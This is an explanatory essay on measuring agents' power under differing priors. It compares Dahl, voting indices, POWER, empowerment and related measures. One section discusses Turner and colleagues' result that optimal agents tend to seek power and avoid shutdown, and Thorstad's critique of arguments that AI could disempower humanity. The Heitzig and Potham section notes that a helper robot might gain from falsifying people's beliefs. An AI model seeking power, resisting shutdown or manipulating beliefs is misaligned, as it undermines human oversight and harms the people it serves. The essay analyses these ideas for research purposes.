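# Measuring power when agents hold different beliefs: one number or a vector

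## What is being measured when agents disagree about the future?

Power here means an agent's ability to bring about what it wants. People often compare agents' power by counting resources such as money, energy or computing hardware, because these help with almost any goal. This gets harder when the usefulness of a resource depends on how the future turns out and the agents disagree about that. Agents can then value the same resources differently, so they can disagree about which of two owners is more powerful even when they agree on what each one owns.

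Jessica Taylor posed the problem in this form with an example in which the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people disagree in a way that seems impossible to resolve because they started from different assumptions. Those who expect a green sun buy solar panels that absorb green light, and those who expect a blue sun buy panels that absorb blue. Taylor thought it wrong to measure each person's power with a single number. She counted at least two, one for how much power the person has if the sun turns green and one for how much they have if it turns blue.

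Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. GreaterWrong (2016), an alternative reader for the forum LessWrong, dates her post to 30 December 2016, and MIRI (2017) listed it among the research updates in its February newsletter. She asked because she wanted an AI system to be able to gain power for a user even when it has no good way to judge hard-to-check facts, such as the future color of the sun.

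She started from Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano defined the control problem as a gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can serve other values. This definition has a problem if human values are harder to satisfy than some others, since a gap would then remain however good the control. He answered that very different values share many instrumental subgoals, meaning things worth having for the sake of something else, and that performance on those shared subgoals can be used as the measure. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants to cure a disease and to someone who wants to build a cathedral.

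Taylor replied that the sharing is incomplete. Green-absorbing panels are valuable to a person who expects a green sun (or who cares more about futures with one, which she treated as equivalent) and nearly worthless to a person who expects a blue one. An AI that gathers power for its user should therefore gather the kind that user values. For a user with no settled view, she suggested copying the overall mix of panels that people buy.

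### Why the priors have to differ

A *state* is one complete way the future could turn out. The sun example has two states, green and blue. An agent's *prior* is the probability it assigns to each state before seeing the evidence. *The Complexity of Agreement* notes that much work in AI, economics and philosophy models people as starting with a prior and updating it as they gather information.

Taylor put the disagreement in the priors. Two people with the same prior can also disagree because they have seen different evidence, and each can even know that the other disagrees. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states a theorem that limits this. If two people share a prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then those probabilities must be equal.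 Learning that someone else holds a different opinion is itself evidence, and a person who takes it into account will revise their own. So if the buyers of solar panels have common knowledge of one another's opinions and still disagree, they cannot have started from a common prior.

Some theorists doubt that different priors make sense. *The Complexity of Agreement* asks what caused the priors to differ. If the cause was different life experience, then the agents started with the same prior, and what looked like different priors were beliefs they had already updated on different information. This is a serious worry about whether the buyers are being rational, but it matters less for measurement. Wherever their beliefs came from, the buyers own different panels, and anyone comparing their power needs a way to compare the panels.

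### Ada and Ben

The difficulty arises even with two buyers, Ada and Ben, who each have 50 to spend on panels. Each panel costs 1 and absorbs one of two colors. It yields one unit of energy if the sun turns that color and nothing if it turns the other. Ada gives green a probability of 0.9, while Ben gives it 0.3. Both have logarithmic utility in energy, so each doubling of their energy is worth the same to them, and neither will risk ending up with none.

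Ada chooses a number of green panels *g* and blue panels *b* to maximize 0.9 ln *g* + 0.1 ln *b*, subject to *g* + *b* = 50. At the best split she gains nothing by moving a little money from one type to the other, so 0.9/*g* = 0.1/*b*, and she buys 45 green panels and 5 blue. The same calculation for Ben gives 15 green and 35 blue. Each spends on a state in proportion to the probability they assign to it. Gamblers call this rule Kelly betting, and Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) that it is identical to maximizing expected logarithmic utility.

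A *holding* lists how much of a resource an agent will control in each state. Ada's holding is (45, 5), with the green state first, and Ben's is (15, 35). A *power vector* lists the agent's share of the total in each state.

| | If green | If blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's energy | 45 | 5 |
| Ben's energy | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |
| Ada's share | 75% | 12.5% |
| Ben's share | 25% | 87.5% |

The holding measures absolute power and the power vector measures relative power, and either can change while the other stays the same. If a third buyer arrives and puts 100 into green panels, Ada still has her 45 units of energy under a green sun, but her share of the total falls from 75% to about 28%. If a hailstorm breaks half of everybody's panels, Ada and Ben each lose half their energy but keep the same shares.

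Taylor cared mostly about shares. She expected humans' eventual share of the universe's resources to roughly match their share of power when space colonization begins. Absolute amounts mattered for whether anyone will be able to use those resources at all, which a severe nuclear winter, for instance, could prevent. A follow-up, *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, builds relative power into the definitions. An unknown variable represents the color of the sun, each player chooses an action, and the players then receive nonnegative shares that sum to one.

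### Who is more powerful?

Ada and Ben spent the same amount, and before they went shopping, either could have bought what the other bought. They would therefore be equal under a measure based only on money or available options. After the purchase, we can compare their power in each state by counting the energy each has. If the sun turns green, Ada has three times as much energy as Ben, and if it turns blue, Ben has seven times as much as Ada.

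Power now is harder to state, because it has to combine two future states into one present figure, and for that each state needs a weight. Each agent has an obvious set of weights to hand, its own probabilities. Ada expects her share to be

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 68.75%,

and Ben expects his to be

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 87.5% = 68.75%.

Ada thinks she has more than two thirds of the power and Ben less than a third. Ben thinks the reverse, so their estimates of their own power add up to 137.5%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and both would accept every entry in the table above. They disagree only about how much weight to give the green column relative to the blue one.

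Expected share is a *scalar measure*, a rule that ranks all agents or holdings by giving each a single number. Each prior gives its own version of expected share, and Ada and Ben each rank first in the version computed from their own prior.

### The general formula

The same calculation works for any number of agents and states. Let $w_i$ be agent *i*'s share of total spending and $p_i(s)$ the probability that agent *i* gives to state *s*. If all the agents have logarithmic utility, agent *i*'s share of the resource in state *s* is

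$$\frac{w_i\,p_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(s)}$$

where the sum runs over all the agents. For Ada in the green state this is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.45/0.60, which is 75%.

The formula does not depend on the equal prices in the example. If green panels cost twice as much as blue ones, Ada would still spend 45 on green and Ben 15. Each would get half as many green panels as before, so their shares would stay at 75% and 25%. This is why Beygelzimer and colleagues arrive at the same expression in a different setting. They study a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. There the total amount of money is the same whatever happens, and the price moves until purchases match sales. In the example with Ada and Ben, the price is fixed, and the total is 60 under a green sun and 40 under a blue one. The shares are the same in both settings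 because prices and totals cancel.

The formula does depend on logarithmic utility. If Ada and Ben only wanted to maximize their expected energy, each would put the whole 50 on the color they thought likelier. Ada would own all the energy if the sun were green, and Ben would own it all if the sun were blue. Ada would then expect a 90% share and Ben would expect 70%, for a total of 160%. Power vectors therefore depend on the agents' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

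In the logarithmic case, let $P(s)$ be the formula's denominator, the average of everyone's probabilities for state *s*, weighted by spending. Under its own beliefs, agent *i* expects a share equal to $w_i$ multiplied by the sum over states of $p_i(s)^2/P(s)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the agent's beliefs match the average exactly. Every agent therefore expects a share at least as large as its share of spending. These self-estimates add up to 100% if all agents agree and to more than 100% if any two differ.

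Ada and Ben arrive at the same 68.75% because they spend equal amounts. When two agents do this, the difference between their self-estimates reduces to the sum over states of $p_1(s) - p_2(s)$, which is zero because each agent's probabilities add up to 1.

### What an excess over 100% implies

Such overcounts also appear in the economics of bargaining. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) reviews models in which two players divide a dollar and hold different priors about who will make the next offer. Yildiz measures their optimism by adding the probabilities that each player assigns to making the offer themselves, then subtracting one. The result is the amount by which each player's estimate of their own chance exceeds the other player's estimate of it. The corresponding figure for Ada's and Ben's expected shares is 37.5%. Yildiz also adds up what each player expects to get from bargaining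 and calls the total the "perceived size of the pie".

When agents' expected shares add up to more than 100%, some deals can become impossible. Suppose an outsider offers to take over all the panels and pay Ada and Ben each a fixed percentage of the total energy, whatever it turns out to be. Ada expects 68.75% but dislikes risk, so she would accept as little as 62.7%. Ben would accept as little as 60.1%. These minimums add up to about 123%, so no fixed split can satisfy both. An arrangement that depends on the state does much better, and the panels they already own provide one, giving Ada most of the green energy and Ben most of the blue.

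The evidence that the overcount is a sign of coming conflict is weak. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) test the old idea that wars break out when both sides expect to win. They try several definitions of mutual optimism, including one in which the two sides' estimates of winning sum to more than one. Mutual optimism is not both necessary and sufficient for war under any of these definitions, and they show that war can occur even when both sides are almost completely pessimistic. In their model, optimism comes from private information, while Ada's comes from her prior, so the result does not carry over directly. But Yildiz works with different priors, as in the sun example, and reports that players who stay optimistic enough for long enough reach agreement at once. In the models he reviews, long delays appear when a deadline is close or when the players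 expect to learn during the talks who was right.

### Comparing without weights

Some comparisons need no probabilities. If one agent has more than another in every state, both can agree that it is ahead. Comparing agents only in this way produces a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Ada and Ben are unranked because she is ahead under green and he is ahead under blue.

Either agent can lead in both states with a large enough budget. Ada puts a tenth of her budget into blue panels and Ben puts seven tenths of his, so she leads under a blue sun only if her budget is more than seven times his. Ben needs a budget more than three times hers to lead in both states, because he puts three tenths of his budget into green panels and she puts in nine tenths of hers.

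## What do existing measures of power assume about beliefs and goals?

Ada and Ben can be ranked once someone puts weights on the two states. Most existing measures of power use weights of some kind to give every agent a number. The weights come from a probability distribution over how other people will behave, what the agent might want, or what its actions will lead to. It also matters whose distribution this is, but many definitions don't specify it.

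A *goal distribution* is an evaluator's probabilities over what an agent might want. It is separate from a prior over states, because an evaluator can know exactly what Ada wants without knowing what color the sun will turn, or the reverse. A measure that handles uncertainty about goals may therefore not account for disagreement over states.

### Changing what someone else does

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), measured power by its effect on another person's behavior. In his account, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Let $p_1$ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes some action, and $p_2$ the probability that B does it if A does not take that action. The amount of A's power is

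$$M = p_1 - p_2.$$

Dahl imagined a student with a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98. Zero means no power, and a negative number means A's action makes the response less likely.

The formula does not specify whose probabilities to use. Dahl and two colleagues estimated them from voting records when they ranked 34 US senators by influence between 1946 and 1954. They compared how often the Senate passed a measure when a given senator voted for it and when he voted against it. But a senator who merely guessed correctly how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The records show what happened after each vote, but $p_2$ concerns what would have happened if the senator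 had done nothing, which an evaluator has to estimate using a model of the Senate.

The rankings also depended on the subject. Senator Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy and was in the second-lowest group on tax and economic policy. Senator Millikin came second on tax and economic policy but was in the bottom half on foreign policy. Power can also differ in the range of responses a person can bring about, the number of people affected and the change in probability, and Dahl saw no valid way to combine these into one scale. For example, he could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought the question of who had more power had no answer unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable, and that whether to do so depended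 on the purpose of the research.

This resembles the problem of the two suns, except that the Senate votes on both foreign policy and taxes, so a senator who is strong on only one still gets to use that strength. Strength in a state of the world that never comes about goes unused. Weights on issues can express how much each issue matters, but weights on states must also reflect how likely each state is.

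In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that an adequate measure must also include the cost to A of acquiring or using the power and the cost to B of refusing. He called the second cost the strength of A's power. With Dahl's change in probability, this makes at least three figures. Harsanyi also developed a separate game-theoretic measure of strength for cases where each side can put pressure on the other. His companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), extends the amount and strength of power to larger groups.

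Measuring power by what each party would lose or give up requires both parties' beliefs. Suppose Ada offers Ben ten units of her green-sun energy in return for a favor. If he refuses, he loses the chance of that energy, and this loss is three times as large when computed with Ada's probability of 0.9 as with his own 0.3. Ben decides using his own probability, so the strength of Ada's power over him should be computed with his prior. What Ada gives up by making the offer should be computed with hers, at least if the aim is to explain whether she will make it. Using one prior for both figures would therefore make at least one of them wrong.

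### Being decisive in a vote

Measures of power can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) compared five formal definitions and found at least four distinct meanings among them. In one of his examples, three people have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no influence over one another. Dahl's formula gives each person zero power over the others, while a voting index gives each a power of one third.

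A voting index measures how often a voter can change the result of a vote. Two of these indices are especially well known. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, defines the Penrose–Banzhaf index by going through every possible group of other voters who might support a proposal. Voter *i* is decisive if the proposal fails with only that group's support and passes when *i* joins it. With *n* voters there are $2^{n-1}$ such groups, so the index is

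$$\frac{\text{number of groups for which } i \text{ is decisive}}{2^{n-1}}.$$

This is the probability that *i* is decisive if each of the others votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the rest.

Voter *i*'s Shapley–Shubik index is *m(i)/n*!, where *n*! is the number of possible orders of the *n* voters and *m(i)* is the number of those orders in which *i*'s vote first brings the total up to the number needed to pass. The index is also the probability that *i* is decisive under a different model, in which all voters share an unknown tendency to vote yes and every value of that tendency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. *Straffin meets Condorcet* credits Straffin (1977) with describing both indices through probability models of this kind. Freixas and Pons (2019) derive six well-known indices from a single probabilistic approach.

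One member of a committee has two votes, two others have one vote each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The large voter is decisive unless both small voters vote no, which defeats the proposal however the large voter votes. If the small voters vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that both vote no is 1/4, so the large voter is decisive with probability 3/4. Under the Shapley–Shubik model that chance is 1/3, so the probability is 2/3. Counting the orders in which members can vote yes also gives 2/3, because the large voter brings the total to three in four of the six orders, those where it does not come first.

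An evaluator who knows the small voters might use neither model. If the two small voters always agree, and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the large voter is decisive half the time. If they always disagree, exactly one of them votes yes, and the large voter is always decisive. A small voter is decisive only when the large voter votes yes and the other small voter votes no. The table gives the results, assuming that when the small voters always agree or always disagree, the large voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of them.

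| How the others vote | Large voter decisive | Each small voter decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Small voters always agree | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Shubik model | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| All votes independent | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Small voters always disagree | 1 | 1/4 |

We can treat whether the small voters are allies or rivals as a state, like the color of the sun. The large voter's power is 1/2 if they are allies and 1 if they are rivals. An evaluator who thinks they are rivals with probability *q* will put the large voter's power at 1/2 + *q*/2. For the large voter in this committee, the Banzhaf figure matches this value at *q* = 1/2, and the Shapley–Shubik figure matches it at *q* = 1/3.

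These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a member of another committee is known to be decisive in 70% of votes. The large voter ranks above them by the Banzhaf index and below them by the Shapley–Shubik index. So two people who know all the rules and weights can disagree about who is more powerful if they have different beliefs about whether two colleagues get along.

Power figures from a single model can also add up to more than 100%, as Ada's and Ben's separate estimates do. The committee's three Banzhaf figures come from one model and add up to 125%, because more than one voter can be decisive in the same vote. The Shapley–Shubik figures add up to exactly 100%, because exactly one voter tips the total in each order.

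Napel defends the usual practice of ignoring what is known about the actual voters, because the aim is often to compare rules or design fair ones before anybody knows who will hold the seats or what they will vote on. This is a good reason to use a standard model, but the model still affects the advice. If votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, a citizen's chance of being decisive within a constituency falls with the square root of its population. For citizens to have equal influence, a constituency with four times as many people should therefore have a delegate with twice the voting power. Napel notes that how convincing this rule is depends on how far one believes, or chooses to believe, its assumptions about voters.

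### Listing what an agent can bring about

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) postpone the choice of a probability model. They study procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. An agent's *menu* is the set of outcomes it can bring about as its own preferences vary and everyone else's stay fixed. They call an agent's influence over outcomes that matter to itself its freedom, and its influence over outcomes that matter to others its power over them. In a yes-or-no vote, freedom and power are the same because the same result matters to everyone.

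In the committee, the large voter's menu contains both results if at least one small voter wants the proposal to pass. If neither does, it contains only rejection. The menus therefore form a list with one entry for each combination of other people's preferences, much as a power vector has one entry for each state.

Basteck and Lojkine compare such lists in two ways. They say that one procedure gives an agent more freedom than another if the agent's menu always contains everything it would have contained under the other procedure, whatever the others want, and sometimes contains more. This needs no probabilities, but it leaves many pairs unranked. They also count the outcomes on the menu. When the others' preferences are uncertain, they take the average count, which in a yes-or-no vote equals

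$$1 + \text{the probability of being decisive}.$$

For the large voter, this average is 1.75 with independent votes and about 1.67 under the Shapley–Shubik model. Averaging makes the ranking complete again, but the ranking once again depends on someone's beliefs about the other voters.

Basteck and Lojkine see menus as a way past an old dispute about whether to measure power from the rules alone or from the actual situation. Their measure can use the other voters' real preferences and still count what the agent could do, rather than what it will do. This works well when the evaluator knows those preferences, but it does not help two evaluators who disagree about them unless one menu contains the other in every case that either evaluator thinks possible.

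Another problem with counting options is that a new option raises the count even when it adds little, as when a person who can already travel in a red car gets the option of a blue one. Basteck and Lojkine partly address this by treating two outcomes as the same for an agent if the agent would be indifferent between them under every preference it might have. Green and blue panels would remain separate under this rule, but we could not tell from the count which type is more useful.

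### Averaging over what the agent might want

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, but it measures how well the agent can do at each goal. It models the world as a set of positions, with known probabilities that each action will move the agent from one position to another. It calls these positions "states", though each is a situation at one moment rather than a complete future. It represents a goal as a *reward function*, which gives each position a number.

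Their measure, POWER, averages over a goal distribution *D*. For each reward function *R*, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts at position *s* and acts as well as possible, where a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

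Suppose the reward for each position is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move freely between two positions, or stay in either, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. But POWER depends on the goal distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered rewards being shut down, being shut down has the highest POWER.

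Averaging over goals doesn't capture differences in belief, as the sun example shows. Suppose Ada or Ben might want energy for heating, computing or growing food, and every use gives the same reward per unit of energy. With Ada's probability of 0.9 for a green sun, her panels have an expected output of 41 units and Ben's have 17. With Ben's probability of 0.3, hers have 17 and his have 29. Because the reward per unit is the same for all three goals, averaging over them doesn't change which panels rank higher, and adding more goals of this kind wouldn't either. The ranking depends on the probability of a green sun, which in POWER is part of the known probabilities of moving between positions. The goal distribution could change the ranking only if it included goals that depend on the color of the sun, such as wanting energy only under a green one.

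Turner and colleagues' main results hold for most goal distributions, so they do not depend on choosing one. To define "most", they start with any goal distribution and relabel the positions, which moves the rewards from one position to another. If one position offers a relabeled copy of all the options at a second position, then at least as many relabelings give the first position more POWER than the second as give it less. This result supports their conclusion that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown.

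Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates POWER as an expectation over someone's credences about rewards and questions what counting relabelings can establish. An agent acts on its own credences, which already include any uncertainty about rewards, so the relabelings don't help predict what it will do. They could matter if the agent's designers might easily have given it the relabeled goals instead, but this needs an argument about designers. Thorstad gives the analogy of someone who can help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts count against helping her, but this is no reason to expect a person of even moderate decency to do anything else.

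He also shows that the count depends on how a modeler divides up the possibilities. His *Dreamland* example replaces the single shutdown position with a large network of harmless ones, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine such positions, free movement among them and independent random rewards, POWER is 9/10, compared with 2/3 for two positions outside. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most goals would favor entering Dreamland. If that seems wrong because the new positions hardly differ, we need to know how the agent values them, which the count does not measure.

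Thorstad's main target is the argument that advanced AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He does not dispute the mathematics, and Turner and colleagues state that POWER depends on the distribution over goals. His criticism shows that measuring power by counting over many goal distributions requires choosing which goals to treat alike. Even if that choice were made perfectly, the measure would still depend on someone's prior about facts such as the color of the sun.

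### Several agents with one shared model

The formula above describes an agent facing a world whose behavior it knows. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, adds other players. Each player has a *type*, which determines its goal, and all players know the probability distribution from which the types come. Hold the other players' strategies fixed, meaning the rule by which each chooses an action given its type. A player's POWER is then the average, over the player's own possible types, of the best reward it can expect:

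$$\mathrm{POWER}_i=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_i\mid t_i,a_i\right]\right],$$

where $t_i$ is player *i*'s type, $a_i$ its action and $r_i$ its reward. The inner average covers the other players' types and actions.

Stavrianos proves that in games where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match while the second wins 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, the first wins every round, but the second could win every round by switching, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the sum falls to 1.

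In the coin game, the excess comes from a mistake and disappears when both players play well. The excess in Ada's and Ben's self-estimates comes from their different priors. Stavrianos rules out such differences by giving everyone the same distribution over types.

A commenter on the post objected that the multi-agent version also requires the evaluator to work out what the other players will do. Considering only equilibria, where every player is responding as well as possible to the others, helps, but a game can have several equilibria, and players can disagree about which one they are in.

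### Control without goals

Another measure avoids goals altogether. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trace it to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), who called it *empowerment*. It measures how much information an agent's actions could carry about what happens next. For a single choice of action *a* followed by a result *s′*, it is

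$$\max_{\pi}\, I_\pi(a;s'),$$

where π is a rule for choosing actions at random and *I* is the mutual information, the average amount that knowing the action tells us about the result. Information theory calls this maximum the *channel capacity* between actions and results. An agent that can reliably produce any one of *k* different results has an empowerment of log₂ *k* bits, so a reliable choice between two results is worth one bit.

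Empowerment needs no goal distribution, but it does need probabilities for what each action leads to. Suppose one button turns on a lamp only if the sun is green, and another does so only if it is blue. The observed outcome includes both the lamp and the sun's color. If the sun is the right color for a button, choosing whether to press it gives one bit of control, and otherwise it gives none. Each button's empowerment in bits is therefore the probability of its color. Under Ada's prior, the green button gives 0.9 bits and the blue one 0.1. Under Ben's, they give 0.3 and 0.7. Ada and Ben disagree about which button gives its owner more control, even though the measure does not depend on what either of them wants.

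### Whose beliefs does a helper use?

Heitzig and Potham go further than most in separating people's beliefs from those of the evaluator. They want a robot to increase human power without having to guess what anyone's goal is. In their measure, a goal is a set of results that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal *g*, the robot estimates the probability *V(g)* that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power in bits is

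$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Setting ζ above 1 makes unreliable control count for less. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain results is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results of probability 1/2 each, is worth zero. The measure weights all goals equally, so the list of goals takes the place of a goal distribution. Heitzig and Potham also show that empowerment is never larger than their measure when ζ = 1, people are fully rational and each goal is a single result.

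To estimate *V(g)*, the robot first predicts what the person would do to reach the goal, given the person's own beliefs about how other people behave. It assumes that the person expects the worst from the robot within the limits of what the robot has promised. It then uses its own predictions of what everyone will do to work out how often the person's behavior would succeed. For example, if a driver believes that oncoming cars will keep right but the robot expects them to keep left, the robot predicts that the driver will keep right and lowers its estimate of the driver's chance of getting home to account for the resulting collisions.

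Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a problem with this separation. If people would do better with false beliefs about one another, the robot may have a reason to make those beliefs false. They suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people expect others to do and what the others are likely to do.

The separation also does not address Taylor's problem. People may have their own beliefs about other people's behavior, but the robot uses one model of how the world works in both steps, including the chance of each color of sun. With ζ = 2 and four goals, one for each combination of lamp and sun, a robot with Ada's prior scores the green button at 0.70 bits and the blue button at −0.27. A robot with Ben's prior scores them at −0.58 and 0.10. A robot with Ada's prior would therefore try to empower Ben by giving him the green button, even though Ben would judge the blue one better. To do what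 Taylor asked of an assistant, the robot would have to use Ben's prior when it measures Ben's power.

The robot must also combine the power of different people. Write *X* for $2^W$, roughly the number of goals a person can reliably achieve. Heitzig and Potham give the robot the reward

$$U=-\left(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta},$$

where the sum runs over people, ξ controls aversion to inequality between them, and η, which is greater than 1, discourages trading power at one time for power at another. They set ξ to 1. If two people have one binary choice each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's choice raises that person's term to 1, and the total then exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains. The robot therefore cannot justify taking away someone's last choice by giving more options to somebody who already has a choice.

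This rule protects people who have few options, but the robot's own model determines who counts as having few. If the robot counts Ben's blue panels as nearly worthless, it may judge that he needs help when he thinks he is well off, or take away panels that he considers his best resource. There is little practical evidence so far. In a small simulated grid, a robot trained on the measure learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way. The experiment had only one person and an undisputed layout, so it did not test how the measure handles several people or different priors.

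### Where the probabilities come from

The measures differ in how far they allow for differing beliefs. In Harsanyi's measure, each cost can be calculated using the beliefs of the person who bears it. Basteck and Lojkine's menus can be left as a list until someone supplies probabilities. The other measures need a single probability model to produce a number, even when they average over many goals.

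| Measure | What the probabilities cover | Whose they are | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | B's response, with and without A's action | The evaluator's | One number for each pair of people and kind of response |
| Harsanyi | B's response and each side's costs | The evaluator's for the response; each side's own can be used for its costs | Separate figures for amount, cost and strength |
| Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices | Other people's votes | A standard model chosen by the evaluator | One number for each voter |
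| Basteck and Lojkine | Nothing for comparing menus; others' preferences for averaging their size | The evaluator's | A list of menus, or an average size |
| POWER | The agent's goals and the effects of its actions | The evaluator's | One number for each position |
| Multi-agent POWER | All players' types and actions | Shared by all players | One number for each player |
| Empowerment | The effects of actions | The evaluator's | A number of bits |
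| Heitzig and Potham | People's behavior and the effects of actions, with a list of possible goals | The robot's, except that people's beliefs about one another help predict what they do | Bits for each person, then one total |

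## Why can no single number agree with everyone's ranking?

Most existing measures of power require choosing one set of probabilities. No formula can avoid this choice and still agree with both Ada and Ben, because they rank some holdings in opposite orders and a single number can match only one of their rankings.

A *judge* is anyone who ranks holdings by the energy they expect from each, using their own prior. Ada and Ben, as judges, rank their two holdings in opposite orders. Ada values her own holding at 41 units and Ben's at 17, while Ben values Ada's at 17 and his own at 29.

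### Any two different priors conflict

The same conflict arises for every pair of different priors. Let *p* and *q* be two priors that differ. The probabilities in each add up to 1, so *p* cannot be higher in some states without being lower in others, and there must be at least one state *s* where *p(s)* is larger than *q(s)*. Choose any number *c* between *q(s)* and *p(s)*, and compare two holdings:

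- *x* gives one unit in state *s* and nothing in any other state.
- *y* gives *c* units in every state.

Both judges value *y* at *c*. The judge with prior *p* values *x* at *p(s)*, which is more than *c*, and the judge with prior *q* values it at *q(s)*, which is less. They rank *x* and *y* in opposite orders, so no single number can match both rankings. For Ada and Ben, *s* can be the green state and *c* can be 0.6. Ada would rather have one unit that arrives only under a green sun than 0.6 units for certain, and Ben would rather have the certain 0.6 units.

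The argument also works for judges who dislike risk. Suppose both have logarithmic utility. Let *x* give two units in state *s* and one unit in every other state, and let *y* give $2^c$ units in every state. The expected utility of *x* is then *p(s)* ln 2 for one judge and *q(s)* ln 2 for the other, and the expected utility of *y* is *c* ln 2 for both.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the priors are. Suppose someone offers one unit of green energy in exchange for some blue. Ada gains if she gives up fewer than 9 blue units, because she thinks green is nine times as likely as blue. Ben gains only if he gives up fewer than 3/7 of a unit. They disagree about every rate in between, which covers most exchanges anyone would propose. If Ben's probability for green were 0.89 instead of 0.3, his limit would be about 8.1, and a number computed from Ada's prior would be wrong for him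 only at rates between 8.1 and 9. So a single number can be a good approximation when beliefs are close, but it can't be exactly right for both judges.

### Packing two numbers into one

A real number can have any number of digits, so one number can store two. If we alternate the digits of Ada's two amounts, 45 and 05, starting with green, we get 4055. Ben's 15 and 35 become 1355. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both of a person's amounts from that person's number.

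However, the order of the packed numbers depends on the packing rule. Starting with green puts Ada ahead by 4055 to 1355. Starting with blue puts Ben ahead by 3155 to 0455. Neither rule reflects how likely a green sun is. A packed number can also jump when the holding barely changes. With green first, (10, 0) becomes 1000 and (9, 9) becomes 99. Someone who unpacks the numbers to compare them fairly is using two numbers again.

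*Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) gives a general version of this trick. It starts from a list of yes-or-no questions about a holding, such as whether it provides at least 20 units under a green sun. A yes to question *n* adds $r^n$ to the total, where *r* is less than 1/2, so each yes counts for more than all the later ones combined. With suitable questions, the total never reverses a comparison on which all the judges agree, and different holdings never get the same total. When the judges disagree, the first question that the two holdings answer differently decides which gets the higher total. Ada's holding provides at least 20 units under a green sun but not under a blue one, and Ben's does the opposite, so the order of these two questions can decide who ranks higher. The paper uses the same fact in one of its proofs, which swaps two questions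 to reverse the ranking of a pair.

Even some complete rankings, which compare every pair of options, have no numerical version. *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) mentions one, in which someone compares two quantities in strict order of importance. Suppose a person ranks options by green energy and uses blue energy only to break ties. For every amount *g* of green energy, a numerical version would have to leave a gap between the numbers for (*g*, 0) and (*g*, 1), and the gaps for different amounts could not overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, but there are more possible amounts of energy than there are fractions. So no numerical version of this ranking exists.

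### What the judges agree on

The judges still agree about many pairs. The *unanimity order* ranks one holding above another only when every prior under consideration does, and leaves all other pairs unranked. For a set of priors *Π*, holding *x* ranks at least as high as *y* when

$$\sum_s p(s)\,x(s)\;\ge\;\sum_s p(s)\,y(s)\quad\text{for every } p \text{ in } \Pi.$$

This order can rank two holdings even when neither is ahead in every state. Ada's holding of (45, 5) provides more energy than (15, 15) under a green sun but less under a blue one. Ada values the two holdings at 41 and 15, and Ben values them at 17 and 15, so both rank (45, 5) higher. Ben thinks a blue sun is more likely, but not likely enough for ten extra units under a blue sun to make up for thirty fewer under a green one.

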